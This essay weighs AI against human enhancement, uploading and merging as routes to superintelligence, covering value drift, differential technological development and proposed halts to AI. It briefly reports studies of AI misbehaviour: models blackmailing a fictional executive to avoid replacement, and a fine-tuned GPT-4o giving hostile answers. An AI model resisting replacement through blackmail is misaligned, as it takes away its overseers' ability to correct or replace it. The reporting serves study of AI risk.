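Funding is the most obvious difference between the two routes, but at first AI's funding was a result of its success. AlexNet, the network that began the rush to large trained networks in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards made for video games, whose development gamers had paid for. Investors followed once the results were good. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, about sixty times the $650 million that Neuralink raised three months later. In 2000, Yudkowsky had estimated that his own AI project would cost about $300,000 to run for its first three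 years.

Investors paid so much partly because software is cheap to copy. Suppose an improvement costs $100 million to develop and 100 million people want it. A program would cost $1 per person to develop, plus the cost of running it. An implant that needs a $50,000 operation would cost $5 trillion in operations alone. Each implant's decoder also has to be trained on its user's brain signals.

Faster development cycles and easier copying are probably deeper causes of AI's lead than regulation or funding. Even if governments had dropped every restriction on enhancement in 2000 and investors had divided their money equally between the two routes, surgeons would still have had to operate on one person at a time and wait to see how each recovered. An upload would have been as easy to copy as any other program, but somebody would first have had to make one.

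### Whether amplification happened after all

Some defenders of amplification would reject this comparison. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as an increase over natural intelligence. Billions of people now carry phones they can use to search much of the world's published knowledge, translate between languages and consult an AI assistant. On this view, amplification arrived on time and without surgery, but few people noticed because it looked like ordinary consumer electronics.

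This is true of search engines, at least in a modest sense. A search engine cannot solve a problem by itself, so when someone solves one with its help, the gain belongs to the person and the tool together. The size of that gain is harder to determine. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That would be surprising if computers and the web had made those researchers superhuman. But the problems had also become harder, so each researcher may have been far more capable than before and still have made slower progress. Figures for a whole industry cannot separate changes in researchers' ability from changes in the difficulty of their problems.

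A controlled comparison could. Researchers would give the same new problems to people working alone (H), to AI working alone (A) and to people working with AI (T), and calculate

c = T − max(H, A)

If c is above zero, the pair achieves something that neither could alone. For search engines, A is close to zero, so c is the benefit to the user. For the AI systems tested up to mid-2023, c was negative on average. To count as a route to superhuman intelligence, the pair would need to have a positive c and outperform the best unaided experts, on projects that last weeks rather than minutes.

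The trend matters more than any single result. If researchers repeated the comparison each year with the newest systems and c stayed well above zero, amplification would be a lasting route. If T kept rising while c fell to zero, the machine would be supplying the intelligence. Retesting people afterwards without the tool would show whether their own thinking had changed.

Applying the test to the Riemann hypothesis would mean having Claude and Alpöge work on the problem separately for the same amount of time.

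## Whether minds derived from humans would keep human values

AI's lead over the human routes matters more if a machine is less likely than an enhanced person to treat everyone else well. Many advocates of amplification thought a superintelligence with human origins would be safer, because it would start with human motives and nobody would have to specify them.

Human values are hard to specify because moral common sense is too complicated to write down in full, and a gap can be disastrous. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic and whose only goal is to get people to places on time. It might begin running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because nothing in its goals makes this bad. A human traffic controller with a memory implant would not need to be told that running people over is wrong.

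The argument from human origin has four steps:

1. People's motives depend on the structure of their brains, together with their upbringing and experience.
2. An enhancement or upload that keeps most of that structure keeps most of the motives, including those nobody can describe.
3. Ordinary human motives are good enough for a superintelligence, or at least better than any that programmers could supply.
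4. The motives last as the mind becomes more intelligent.

Chalmers expected enhanced brains and emulations to share the basic values of the people they came from, though new circumstances might change their other values. Emulations that care about their own survival, for example, might care more about emulations in general than other people do. Both would also inherit human faults, but people at least understand those faults. Chalmers thought this gave humans a good self-interested reason to prefer the human-based routes. He was less sure that it was a moral reason, since other routes might produce a better species.

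In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed "augmentation" among the ways to control a superintelligence's motives. Developers would start with a mind that already had acceptable motives and make it more intelligent. This option is not open to people who build an AI from scratch. Bostrom also warned that the motives might become corrupted as the mind was enhanced.

### Rivalry and the love of power

Human motives include some that would be dangerous in a superintelligence, such as the evolved rivalry that worried Vinge. Yudkowsky added an explanation of why even well-meaning people might be unsafe. He imagined four equally competent hunter-gatherers who want to lead their tribe:

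- One openly wants the privileges.
- Another wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else.
- Another wants to serve the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others.
- The last wants the privileges and lies about it.

Yudkowsky concluded that evolution favors people who seek power while honestly believing that they seek it for others' benefit, because a sincere but overconfident candidate can make grand promises without lying. If he is right, interviewing volunteers for enhancement about their motives would reveal little, even with a lie detector. This is only a hypothesis about evolution, but sincere leaders who find reasons to stay in power are common in history.

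In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had been more hopeful. He pointed out that power corrupted some historical figures and not others, and thought people could tip the balance against corruption. Those who learned to notice their own rationalizations might reliably resist it. But no historical figure had the power of a superintelligence, so a record of resisting ordinary temptations would be only partial evidence of how an enhanced person would behave.

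Yudkowsky noted that other instincts restrain human selfishness, partly because becoming a threat to the whole group was often a bad strategy for our ancestors. He contrasted this with an AI whose only goal is its own survival, which would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

Some of that protection depends on people having roughly equal power. Yudkowsky distinguished between cooperating with near-equals, which is useful to any intelligent being whatever its goals, and remaining a friend when friendship is no longer useful. Humans can do both, but nobody knows how loyal they would be to people who had become helpless by comparison. Vinge suggested thinking about the different ways people relate to animals, which is not very reassuring because many people love some animals and eat others.

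### Changing a brain without changing its motives

If instincts hold one another in check, an enhancement that strengthens one part of the brain might remove the restraint on another. This objection assumes that the brain systems altered to raise intelligence also affect what a person wants. Nobody has raised anyone's intelligence enough to test that assumption directly, so the best evidence comes from patients.

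Parkinson's disease destroys cells that release dopamine, a transmitter involved in both movement and reward. Some drugs for the disease, called dopamine agonists, imitate dopamine. A 2010 study by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues checked 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, compulsive shopping, compulsive sexual behavior and binge eating. It found at least one of these in 17.1 per cent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of the rest. The study examined patients at a single time and did not assign the drugs at random, so it could not prove that the drugs caused the difference. But the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose, which makes a causal effect likely.

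Deep brain stimulation is closer to the implants that futurists imagined. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a device sends steady electrical pulses through them. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on 29 Parkinson's patients they had assessed before the operation and 18 to 24 months after it. The patients moved much better and their thinking had not declined significantly. Yet 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working returned to their jobs. Some patients said they no longer felt like themselves.

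The study had no comparison group, and stimulation was not the only change. Someone who suddenly recovers from years of disability may want a different life even if their basic values are the same. In a 2018 review, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues found that the large literature on personality change after stimulation relied on very few first-hand studies.

The person affected may also be a poor judge of the change. When Catharine Lewis and colleagues interviewed 27 patients about a year after surgery, about a fifth reported a change in their own personality, but more than two fifths of caregivers reported one in the patient. The caregivers were not necessarily right, but the difference suggests that enhancement trials should ask people who knew the volunteers beforehand.

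In a 2004 case described by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, deep brain stimulation relieved a Dutch man's severe Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic, and no medication controlled the mania. With the device off, he was calm but bedridden, and in that state he chose to have it switched back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He knowingly accepted a change in his character to regain the ability to move. Healthy people might accept a similar change for greater intelligence, especially if their rivals already had.

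In frontotemporal dementia, concern for other people can disappear before most of a person's memories do. In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with this disease, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. Changes in moral traits best predicted whether relatives felt the patient had become a different person, and memory loss mattered much less. An enhanced person who passed every memory test could therefore still have lost the motives that made them seem safe.

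All of these patients had damaged brains, and none of the treatments aimed to raise intelligence. The studies show that motives can change while other abilities remain intact or improve, but they do not show how often this would happen to healthy people. An upload would be easier to monitor, since its makers could compare it with a saved version and undo a bad change. Bostrom suggested adjusting emulations' motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. That would give up part of the advantage of starting from a human mind, because somebody would again have to decide which motives the mind should have.

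Artificial neural networks offer an analogy that researchers can test. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. Brains learn differently, but the experiment shows that a narrow change to a complex system can affect its behavior broadly.

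### Growing away from the original

A very long series of improvements might disturb a person's motives even if no single operation does. Vinge came to doubt how much a growing mind could feel for its earlier self by thinking about immortality. He argued that an immortal mind would have to grow, because after a few thousand years at the same capacity it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person.

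Vinge expected a mind derived from a human to be everything the original was and vastly more. He also thought that much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. He did not list affection, and a mind could keep those three without it. An adult can remember loving a toy as a child without feeling anything for it now.

Growth could also blur the boundaries between minds. Vinge imagined beings that copy and merge pieces of themselves, and whose self-awareness grows or shrinks to suit the problem. He doubted that ideas of good and evil based on separate, unchanging minds would still apply to them. If minds merged in this way, it may be unclear whose values they are supposed to preserve.

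Value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about, can occur even when every step looks safe. Suppose each enhancement has a 99 per cent chance of leaving a person's important values intact, and nobody repairs the failures. After 100 enhancements, the chance that those values all remain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The original person might be horrified by the final version even if each version approved of the one after it.

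A good reply is that a mind which cares about its present values will try to protect them. Yudkowsky used the example of Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not want to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. An enhanced person could likewise refuse any change that would make them callous. This protects against changes the person can predict, but much less against side effects, and people cannot inspect their own motives as thoroughly as Yudkowsky hoped a self-modifying AI could. Chalmers added that even a careful mind might take risks in an emergency, if saving the world required a more powerful successor before anyone had time to get its values right.

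Chalmers also considered whether a mind's values might improve as it became more intelligent. On a view he traced to Immanuel Kant, fully rational beings are moral, so if intelligence brings rationality, a superintelligence might be good whatever its origin. On David Hume's view, a being can be perfectly rational and want almost anything. Chalmers leaned toward Hume without being certain. The argument from human origin depends on something like Hume's view, because if reason led every mind to the same morality, starting with a human would offer little advantage.

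In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defended moderate enhancement but argued that radical enhancement threatens people's identities and cuts them off from much of what they value as humans. A person might reasonably want a better memory but have no reason to want to become something that no longer cares about their friends. Agar's argument is mainly about whether enhancement is good for the person enhanced, but it applies equally to everyone who relies on that person's kindness.

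### When there are many enhanced minds

Hanson's argument about selection among uploads is a separate objection, because it applies even if no individual's values change. It works only if minds differ, they can multiply quickly, and nobody effectively limits the copying. It is therefore a serious objection for uploads but much weaker for implants, and weaker still for embryo selection, where each new person takes decades to grow up.

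Yudkowsky described another danger, which does not require copying. He argued that if many independent superintelligences exist, sooner or later one will be an aggressor. He was writing about AIs, but the point applies equally to enhanced people. If each person independently has one chance in a thousand of becoming an aggressor, a group of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Good character on average would not be enough to keep such a group safe unless the other members could contain any aggressors.

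Yudkowsky suggested a property rule for copying. Anyone creating a new person would first have to give that person enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. This would prevent people from making copies they couldn't support, but rich people who wanted copies could still become a larger share of the population. The rule would also need an authority to enforce it, and he assumed that a benevolent superintelligence would already exist to do so.

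### An AI without human selfishness

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether an adult mind had begun as a human baby or an AI baby. The following year he argued that an AI could be safer than a person.

He argued from evolution that selfishness, revenge and resentment are complicated adaptations, extremely unlikely to appear in a program by themselves. He imagined somebody punching an inexperienced AI on the nose. A human would feel an urge to hit back, but the AI might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation, it would need to understand that the attacker meant to harm it and that hitting back could change the attacker's future behavior. Even then, it would retaliate as a means to its existing goals rather than because it wanted revenge for its own sake.

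Yudkowsky applied this to selfishness in general. Human goals evolved to center on the individual because individuals survive and reproduce. An AI designed to help people might take care of itself to do its job, as a carpenter takes care of tools, but it would not have to value itself for its own sake, so its makers would have no selfishness to suppress.

He therefore preferred a Friendly AI to an uploaded human as the first superintelligence, even if a working uploading machine were available. Ideally, he wanted the AI to be obviously more trustworthy than any person or group. Its makers could shut down half the mind of a test version, put false information in its memory and errors in its code, and check whether it still made the right moral decisions. He would accept a less proven AI only if the extra risk was small compared with the risk of waiting, since a war or an unfriendly AI might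 kill everyone in the meantime.

These tests would be an advantage over biological enhancement, because nobody could ethically run them on a person. But they would show only how the AI behaved in the situations its makers thought to test. To build an AI that passed, the makers would also have to work out how to give it human values, which starting from a human mind is supposed to make unnecessary.

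### How the range of possible minds changed the argument

Good evolved motives, like bad ones, do not appear in programs by themselves, since compassion is as complicated as revenge. Yudkowsky recognized this in 2001, when he wrote that lasting friendship toward humans would not arise in an AI unless its programmers put it there. He was confident that they could, and that an AI with the right basic design would correct their mistakes.

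Yudkowsky's later writing gave the difficulty much more weight. His 2008 blog post *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* described all human minds as a tiny dot in an enormous space of possible minds. An enhanced person starts inside that dot, but an AI need not. In 2001 he had used the strangeness of AI mainly to explain why it need not be selfish or rebellious. By 2008 he thought it meant that an AI would almost certainly lack human kindness unless its makers aimed for it very precisely.

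*Value Is Fragile*, from 2009, explained why having nearly all human values might not be enough. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had nearly every human value but lacked boredom, and so might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. This makes starting from a human mind more attractive, because a person already has the whole set of values, including those that no designer would think to list. But it also makes losing even one value during enhancement more dangerous.

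Yudkowsky did not immediately conclude that enhancing humans was the better route, but in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer. He added that he might switch jobs if someone found an enhancement method that was safer and powerful enough to matter.

Language models complicate the choice between a mind that starts as a person and one that starts from nothing, because they are trained on human writing. They can usually recognize that running over pedestrians is bad without a programmer listing it. They can also learn human patterns that Yudkowsky expected an AI to lack. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models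 few other ways to achieve their goals, and the results do not show whether the models were imitating people or reasoning about how to finish their task. Either way, models that did not evolve can still act to protect themselves, and they can know what people value without acting on it.

### Small and large enhancements

For small enhancements, the argument from human origin is sound. Someone who gained six IQ points from embryo selection would still be well within the present human range, and so would their motives, unless the same genes had unexpected effects on character. Society already contains people who differ by much more than that, and it has courts, elections and competitors to restrain the worst of them. The argument shows only that such a person would be no stranger or harder to control than people are now, not that they would be good.

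Large enhancements remove both safeguards. The person's brain may no longer work like any familiar brain, and other people may not be powerful enough to stop them. A mind that starts out human has familiar faults at first, but its origin doesn't guarantee what it will become. This is a reason to enhance people in small steps, with enough time between them for friends and independent observers to notice a change, and with some way to reverse it. Uploads are best suited to this approach because their makers can keep the earlier version, but uploads are also the easiest to copy and speed up.

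Whether a greatly enhanced person would be safer than an AI depends on how well people can shape an AI's motives. If they can shape them no better than chance, the person is a much safer choice, even though the person's values might drift, because the person at least begins with concern for others. If they can shape them as reliably as Yudkowsky hoped in 2001, the AI is safer, because it need not share the person's love of power.

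## How the choice of route shaped plans to reduce AI risk

Someone who expects an enhanced person to be safer than an AI has a reason to want enhancement to come first, but may have no way to make that happen. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered whether enhancement could come first, and only then whether it should, so that people would not become attached to an option that didn't exist.

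Yudkowsky took an extreme case, in which someone scans a person into a computer and slowly upgrades them to superintelligence before anyone builds an AI. A faithful model has to reproduce all the brain's biological accidents, so it needs much more computing power than the brain itself uses. By the time scanners were good enough for uploading, researchers would have spent years studying detailed pictures of working neural circuits. Nobody could upgrade the upload without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. Anyone with this computing power and knowledge could build an AI more easily. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when anyone who understood flight well enough to do so could build the aircraft instead.

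He was right about the order, although AI developers did not need the detailed pictures of the brain. He was less convincing about modest enhancement. He argued that if a treatment cannot make anyone smarter than the smartest people alive, the effort might be better spent on recruiting one of those people to work on AI risk. But there are few such people, and most intend to do other work. A treatment that produced thousands more would help even if none of them were smarter than the smartest people alive today.

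Yudkowsky also sorted strategies by how much cooperation they require. A single group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes a majority, and stopping it usually takes everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible to get. He concluded that people who preferred enhancement should work on speeding it up, and should not ask him to stop working on safe AI in the meantime, because waiting for enhancement would be fatal if AI came first.

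Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) kept the human route open as a side project in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, listing "stable brain emulations" among the research programs worth starting. Neuroscientists would study how to emulate people with known motives, and others would look for ways to prevent dangerous selection among the copies. Yudkowsky and colleagues also doubted that a restrictive global treaty on AI could work, because AI's benefits and competitive advantages were too tempting.

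In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* recommended "differential intellectual progress" as a general rule, which for AI means solving the safety problems before the problems of making AI more capable. But the paper also listed brain-computer interfaces and drugs that improve scientists' thinking among the things that might bring AI sooner. Enhancement could therefore speed up work on safety or on capability.

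### Choosing the order of arrival

The rule adapts differential technological development, an idea Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. The idea is to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive.

When a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then all matter, even if every important technology will arrive eventually if research continues. Bostrom (2014) argued this in *Superintelligence* in response to the common objection that if one country stops developing a technology, another will develop it anyway. He also observed that scientists raise this objection when someone proposes to cut their funding but almost never when someone proposes to increase it.

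For example, he and Yudkowsky both wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer. Suppose each carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 36 per cent.

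This argument concerns order. To decide about speed, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, grows with the time people remain exposed to it. A step risk belongs to a single transition, and hurrying does not necessarily reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. If state risks amount to 0.1 per cent a year, delaying superintelligence by ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay is worthwhile if it lets people reduce the risk of the transition by more than that. Bostrom thought it probably would, because serious work on controlling a superintelligence had barely begun.

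### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom considered several reasons why an uploaded human mind might be a safer first superintelligence than an AI: it would start with human motives, people would better understand its abilities, and its takeoff might be slower. But software designed from scratch can ultimately become more powerful than a copied brain, so uploads would probably go on to build an AI, and people would then face two dangerous transitions.

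Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, w the risk from uploading if uploading comes first, and b the risk from AI in a world that already has uploads. The chance of surviving is 1 − a on the first path and (1 − w)(1 − b) on the second. Uploading first is therefore better only if

b < (a − w)/(1 − w)

If a is 30 per cent and w is 10 per cent, b must be below about 22 per cent. In other words, the uploads would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least a quarter just to make up for the danger they bring. The answer changes greatly with the starting figures:

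| Risk if AI comes first (a) | Risk from uploading (w) | Uploading first is better if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Never better |
| 30% | 25% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 60% | 10% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% |

Two people who agree about uploads can disagree about the plan if one thinks AI is more dangerous. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone should accept the plan even if uploads are fairly dangerous and would make AI only slightly safer.

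It is uncertain whether uploads would reduce b. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) expected that they would, because they could think faster than biological humans and become more intelligent, and so might handle the second transition better. But uploads could also work on making AI more powerful, and if Hanson is right about selection, the uploads who earned the most would be the most numerous. For uploads to reduce b, companies would then have to pay at least as well for safety research as for work on making AI more powerful.

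### What happens if uploading stops halfway

Attempts to create uploads might also produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person's brain. Researchers may understand parts of the brain well enough to build such an AI long before anyone can copy a whole brain. Bostrom considered this worse than either an upload or an AI designed from first principles. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he compared it to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers, which takes less understanding than working them out. The makers of a neuromorphic AI could succeed without understanding what they had built, and, unlike an upload, it would not have a particular person's motives.

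This possibility adds a third outcome to the calculation. Let p be the chance that a push for uploading actually produces uploads, and n the risk if it produces neuromorphic AI instead. The push is worthwhile if

p(1 − w)(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − n) > 1 − a

Suppose that the risk of a bad outcome is 30 per cent for AI (a) and 50 per cent for neuromorphic AI (n), and that uploading carries two separate risks (w and b) of 10 per cent each. Uploading would then have an 81 per cent chance of ending well, against 70 per cent for AI and 50 per cent for neuromorphic AI. The push for uploading improves the odds only if the chance that it leads to uploading rather than neuromorphic AI (p) is above about 65 per cent, and few research programs of this size are that sure to succeed.

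Some outcomes fall between a neuromorphic AI and a true upload. If researchers cannot measure how part of the brain works, they can train a neural network to fill the gap. The network may work well, but each substitution weakens the reason to expect the system to have human motives. The system might behave like the original person for half a minute and then gradually diverge because it learns from experience differently.

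Eth proposed addressing the problem by choosing which tools to develop first. He argued that uploading requires nanoscale probes that can record what happens inside neurons, while neuromorphic AI may not, so better probes would favor uploading. This is a sensible use of Bostrom's principle, though the same probes would also help people who only wanted to copy the brain's learning rules.

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg defended emulation more generally in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), tentatively concluding that it would be safer if it came sooner. Like Hanson, they expected a later arrival to be more sudden, because computers would by then be fast enough to run many copies at once. They also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, the reverse of the order that leads to neuromorphic AI. Safety depended heavily on computer security,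 because anyone who could steal computing time could run stolen or illegal copies. They favored developing emulation openly if computers could be kept secure.

Their argument about hardware has become a reason for caution. Computers are already almost fast enough for the simpler kinds of emulation, but scanning is decades behind. By their reasoning, each year that chips get faster, uploads will arrive more suddenly when they eventually do.

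The worry about neuromorphic AI has also changed, because companies built very capable AI with little help from neuroscience. If a partial brain model is now no more dangerous than the AI that companies would build anyway, a failed push for brain emulation does less harm. But brain research could still bring superintelligence closer by supplying abilities that current systems lack, such as learning as much as a child does from as few examples. Some supporters have found another use for emulation. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, suggests that it could improve people's understanding of human nature enough to help them align AI, or give it goals compatible with human values. The institute acknowledges that researchers disagree about the best way to emulate a brain, what it would cost and how long it would take.

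### Merging with AI

Musk and Altman wanted people to merge with AI rather than try to reach superintelligence before it. In 2016, Musk told a technology conference that even a benevolent superintelligence would leave people in the position of house cats, and suggested adding a layer of AI to the brain. In his blog post *The Merge* (2017), Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better for humans and AI to form one team whose members care about one another. He defined merging broadly, to include electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot.

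Merging people with AI would avoid a contest between them if they shared the same goals, but a connection only carries information and does not make their goals match. A person with a fast link to an AI that has different goals is still in conflict with it, and has also given it access to their brain. Before people can safely merge with an AI, someone has to make sure it shares their goals, which is the problem merging was supposed to avoid.

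Even a well-behaved AI would have a reason to leave its human partner out, because the human is slow. Suppose a project takes an hour of computing and 100 human decisions of one minute each. A merged pair finishes in 2 hours and 40 minutes. If computers become 100 times faster, the computing takes 36 seconds, but the pair still needs more than 1 hour and 40 minutes. A competitor who lets the machine decide everything finishes about 170 times as fast. A better implant could shorten the time spent communicating each decision, but not the time the person needs to think.

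Defenders can reply that the person does not have to approve every step. Brin suggested leaving desires and goals to the organic part of the mind, and a goal can take only a few seconds to state. That would reduce the delay, but the person would then, much like the customer of any AI company, rely on a machine to carry out instructions faster than anyone can check.

Governments could also require a human decision at certain points, which would delay every competitor equally. This is a better answer for decisions such as launching weapons, where speed is not worth the risk. But the protection comes from the law and its enforcement, and people can make the required decisions from a keyboard.

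### Enhancement during a halt to AI

Yudkowsky returned to enhancement after losing hope in the plan he had preferred to it. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was on course to align a superintelligence in time. In March 2023 he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which was close to the strategy he had called impossible fifteen years earlier. He had not found an easy way to do it, but he thought every alternative would end in human extinction.

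Yudkowsky suggested using the extra time from a halt to AI development to make some people much more intelligent, so that they could solve the alignment problem. Enhancement no longer had to outpace AI, because the halt was supposed to stop AI's progress.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, brought the case for a halt to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that anything like present methods would produce a superintelligence with goals nobody had chosen, and that governments should jointly monitor and restrict the powerful chips needed to train it. The book briefly presents enhancement as a promising way to use the time a halt would provide. If alignment is as difficult as they believe, a halt is worthwhile even if enhancement fails, though people would then need another way to end the halt safely.

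AI companies have looked to AI, rather than enhanced humans, for smarter researchers. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to build an AI able to do alignment research at about human level, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team broke up less than a year later, but AI developers still expect AI to do much of this work. Such AIs are quick to make and easy to copy. But people would have to trust their advice on alignment, the subject on which a misaligned AI would have the most reason to mislead them. Enhanced humans would take far longer to produce, but would probably begin with ordinary human motives.

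### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Bostrom saw an obvious difficulty with enhancing people to reduce the risk from AI, which is that smarter people would also build AI faster. Suppose that enhancement multiplies the speed of safety research by s and the speed of AI development by c. If superintelligence was T years away, it is now T/c years away, and the amount of safety work done by then changes from T to

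T × s/c

Enhancement helps if it speeds up safety research more than AI development. If it doubles the speed of both, people do the same amount of safety work in half the time, which neither helps nor hurts. If it triples the speed of safety research but only doubles that of AI development, people do 50% more safety work before advanced AI arrives.

Bostrom expected this for two reasons. AI developers can make progress by trial and error, but controlling a superintelligence requires foresight, because there may be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. More intelligent people would also be more likely to see that the problem needs solving. He added that they would be better at improvising when superintelligence arrived. In The Conversation he concluded that it would be good on balance for "a more competent breed of human" to oversee the transition, even if the transition happened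 somewhat earlier.

Bostrom's first reason has become weaker. Much safety research now depends on experiments, such as retraining a model on insecure code to see what else changes, and nobody could have done these before the models existed. More intelligence does not make a training run finish sooner. However, experiments on models that people can still control may not reveal how a superintelligence would behave, and his argument still holds for what they leave unanswered.

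Time matters for learning from experience as well as for research. Bostrom pointed out that if people mainly need that kind of learning, as countries may need decades to learn to avoid war, making everyone cleverer would only "burn the fuse faster". A treaty on AI probably requires some of this slower learning.

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defended enhancement at greater length. He started with a reversal test. Few people believe that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. He admitted that this is not a proof. People who want a halt have particular reason to doubt the first step, because a less intelligent humanity would have taken longer to invent AI, and they want more time.

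His better argument, which resembles Bostrom's, is that there are many more ways to do harm than good, so doing good requires more knowledge. Anyone can cut a patient with a knife, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build a powerful AI can fail repeatedly and learn each time, while people trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so extra intelligence should help those working on safety more. This argument applies best to people who are trying to make AI safe, and enhancement does not determine how many of them there will be.

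Benson-Tilsen thought it would influence that too:

- If millions of exceptionally able people were already curing diseases and making everyone richer, there would be less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits.
- Leaders of AI companies do not want to die, and if they were smarter they would find it harder to ignore the danger.
- AI researchers can now dismiss critics as less expert than themselves. They could not do so if large numbers of obviously more capable people warned them to stop.

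The history of AI gives these claims only mixed support. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, yet they disagreed about the danger of AI. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio warned publicly that it might threaten human survival, while LeCun called such fears exaggerated. AI companies continued their work despite the warnings. Benson-Tilsen could answer that all three researchers are within the present human range of ability, and that he hopes for people well beyond it.

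He also replied more generally to the objection that many enhanced people would work on AI. If society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, he argued, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it will take intelligence. This may be true, but the solution might not arrive before the additional AI researchers did their damage. A halt would help by restricting what those researchers could do.

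### How long the halt would have to last

The plan's worst problem is time, because the methods Benson-Tilsen favors start with embryos. If repeated selection in the laboratory became safe in 2036, which is optimistic, the first children would be born in 2037 and might finish their doctorates in 2065. A halt that began in 2027 would have to last 38 years before they started work.

A halt could fail at any time during those years if someone ran a secret project or a government withdrew. If the chance of failure were 3 per cent a year, the halt would have about a 31 per cent chance of lasting until 2065. At 1 per cent a year, its chance of lasting that long would be 68 per cent. A treatment that worked on adults would greatly shorten the wait.

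Enforcement would also become harder. Yudkowsky's chapter includes a half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Over 38 years that minimum would fall by 25 points, while the plan would increase the number of people far above it. Inspectors would have to control the supply of chips more and more tightly, and many of the people looking for ways around the controls would be smarter than the inspectors.

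Proposals with a better chance of adoption allow much less time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A child whose parents chose an embryo in late 2026 would be about 13 in 2040. That delay might greatly help ordinary safety research and treaty negotiations, but it would end before any enhanced child could contribute.

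Unequal access is a further objection. Benson-Tilsen argued that widespread enhancement would strengthen the majority of people, who do not want anyone to build a dangerous AI, and help them restrain the few who do. He made wide availability a condition of this argument because a small group with sole access might escape everyone else's control. Wide availability would be expensive. About 130 million children are born each year, and screening embryos for a tenth of them would cost $650 billion a year at the highest price that companies charged in 2025, or $78 billion at the lower price of $6,000, before the cost of IVF.

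Solving alignment would take far fewer people, perhaps a few thousand. A government in a hurry could enhance only those people and postpone enhancing everyone else, which would create the sinister elite that Vinge's reviewer had warned about. The government would also be selecting, as embryos, the people who would design the first superintelligence about thirty years later.
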